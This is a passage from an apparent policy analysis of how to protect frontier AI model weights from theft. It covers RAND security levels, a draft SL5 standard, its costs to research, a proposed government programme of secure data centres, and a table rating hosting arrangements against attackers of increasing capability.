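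A developer with new sites under construction can include these features from the start. The draft's acknowledgements include Jason Kichen, the head of security at Fluidstack, Anthropic's partner for its data centres in Texas and New York. Fluidstack therefore probably knows what SL5 would involve, but that isn't evidence that it is building either site to the draft. Anthropic's October goals for physical security are also encouraging but don't amount to SL5. Similarly, a lease on a dedicated building would show only that OpenAI has no neighbouring tenants.

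The most promising arrangement may be for a hyperscaler with security-cleared staff to run a new building for a single developer, while the developer's own staff control the outgoing cables and approve every entry. The developer would still depend on the hyperscaler's honesty, but less than in an ordinary cloud region.

### The cost in speed

Much of the burden would fall on researchers. The draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave, so someone who now tests an idea on the model within minutes would have to wait for the code to pass review and be signed. At SL4, RAND calls for at least 24 hours between proposing and making a change to the software that controls access to the weights. Ten such changes, each depending on the last, would take at least ten days.

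Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the damage by letting researchers, and the models themselves, run experiments on a less restricted part of the isolated network. The experiments can query the protected model but can't read its weights. This would suit work on training methods better than it would suit interpretability research, which studies a model's internals and often needs the weights.

SL5 would also make the system less reliable, because if it broke down, staff would have to leave it down rather than connect an outside device to diagnose the fault. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others called such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

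Rosen accepts that stronger security could slow model development (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). If only one developer strengthened its security, it would probably fall behind the others.

### The case for government help

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on securing weights, argues that the market won't produce enough security, both because of this competition and because a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft or from tampering with its models. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a government programme to develop the tools and buildings before anyone urgently needs them.

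The programme would begin with a study of whether existing sites could be adapted. The Defense or Energy Department would then fund small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train new ones. If those worked, the government would build full-scale data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It would own them and run them with private companies, much as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. Hackers from American intelligence agencies and the military would attack important AI systems every three months to test their security.

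The price is large but comparable to Anthropic's $50 billion data-centre programme. The stronger argument for involving the government is that it has things a developer can't buy, such as intelligence about foreign spies, legal powers to investigate staff, and teams that attack systems as a state would. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, goes further than Nevo and says developers should have to do more.

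Nevo suggests that the pilot sites could provide emergency protection for models that are found, after training, to be dangerous. This part of the plan could be used soonest, but by the time a model was moved, its weights would have spent months in a less secure place, and a spy could already have taken a copy saved late in training.

A government-owned site would also give that government physical control of the machines, so although the site protects the weights from other states, it offers very little protection from its owner. A developer worried mainly about Chinese spies might accept this, but a foreign customer might not.

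### The objection that states always get in

RAND's examples give some support to its most pessimistic experts, who thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The examples include breaches of American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, both of which had invested heavily in security. RAND also lists entry into isolated networks among the methods attackers have actually used.

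The main defence against the most capable states is to use many independent layers of security. RAND recommends two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If, for illustration, a state had a 50% chance of breaking any one layer, its chance of breaking all of them would be 25% at SL3, about 6% at SL4 and 0.4% at SL5.

The weakness of this answer is that it assumes the layers are independent. If there is also a 5% chance that the state can recruit someone able to bypass every layer, its chance against eight layers rises from 0.4% to about 5.4%. Adding more layers would hardly reduce that, so rules requiring two people in the room may matter more than another firewall.

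Leading states can also try repeatedly, since they can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If SL4 stopped 80% of these operations and a state made five independent attempts on the same model, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A defence that usually stops a single attempt is therefore not enough unless the developer also notices failed attempts and learns from them.

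Strong defences would be worth having even if the pessimists are right that nobody can guarantee safety from an OC5 operation. Every state has a limited number of highly skilled operators, and an operation that takes two years may deliver a model that is already out of date. Delaying a theft is especially valuable while models are improving this quickly.

States also have growing reasons to steal model weights. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption systems, Faisal reports. A state that stole the right model might be able to use it to reproduce those discoveries and then read encrypted messages it had collected years earlier.

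### The four arrangements against each attacker

RAND's 2024 grades are based on an attacker's people, time and money, but AI now lets small groups do more. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Claude to break into OpenAI in September 2026. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) notes that the work was part of a bug-hunting programme. The break-in is not known to have reached any weights, but it shows that defenders can no longer assume that an attacker with few people is weak.

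The table gives estimates of whether each arrangement would stop most serious attempts to steal a model that is on sale in late 2026. The estimates are for a careful developer, an average AI-focused cloud, and a new data centre run by a developer with little experience of doing so. "E" marks an estimate directly supported by tests, incidents, outside reviews or a company's own admission. "J" marks a judgement based on the arguments in earlier sections.

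| Arrangement | OC1: amateur | OC2: lone professional | OC3: criminal group or insider | OC4: ordinary state operation | OC5: top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | Very likely (J) | Likely (J) | Uncertain (J) | Unlikely (J) | Very unlikely (J) |
| One hyperscaler | Very likely (J) | Likely (J) | Likely (J) | Unlikely (E) | Very unlikely (J) |
| Several hyperscalers | Very likely (J) | Likely (J) | Uncertain (E) | Unlikely (E) | Very unlikely (J) |
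| AI-focused cloud | Likely (J) | Uncertain (E) | Unlikely (J) | Very unlikely (J) | Very unlikely (J) |

Only four of the 20 estimates have direct support, and that support is incomplete. The OC3 estimate for several hyperscalers is based on the reported ratings of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the OC4 estimate is based on Anthropic's statement about its safeguards. For one hyperscaler, the evidence is the 2023 theft of Microsoft's signing key, which is not known to have exposed any weights. The OC2 estimate for AI-focused clouds comes from SemiAnalysis's tests. The best of those clouds would probably do about as well as a hyperscaler if the developer rented whole machines.

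A site built to the SL5 draft would do better than any of the four. If it worked as intended, it would probably stop most OC4 operations and have a reasonable chance against OC5, whether a developer or a hyperscaler ran it. But it could protect only a model that the developer had never put on an ordinary cloud.
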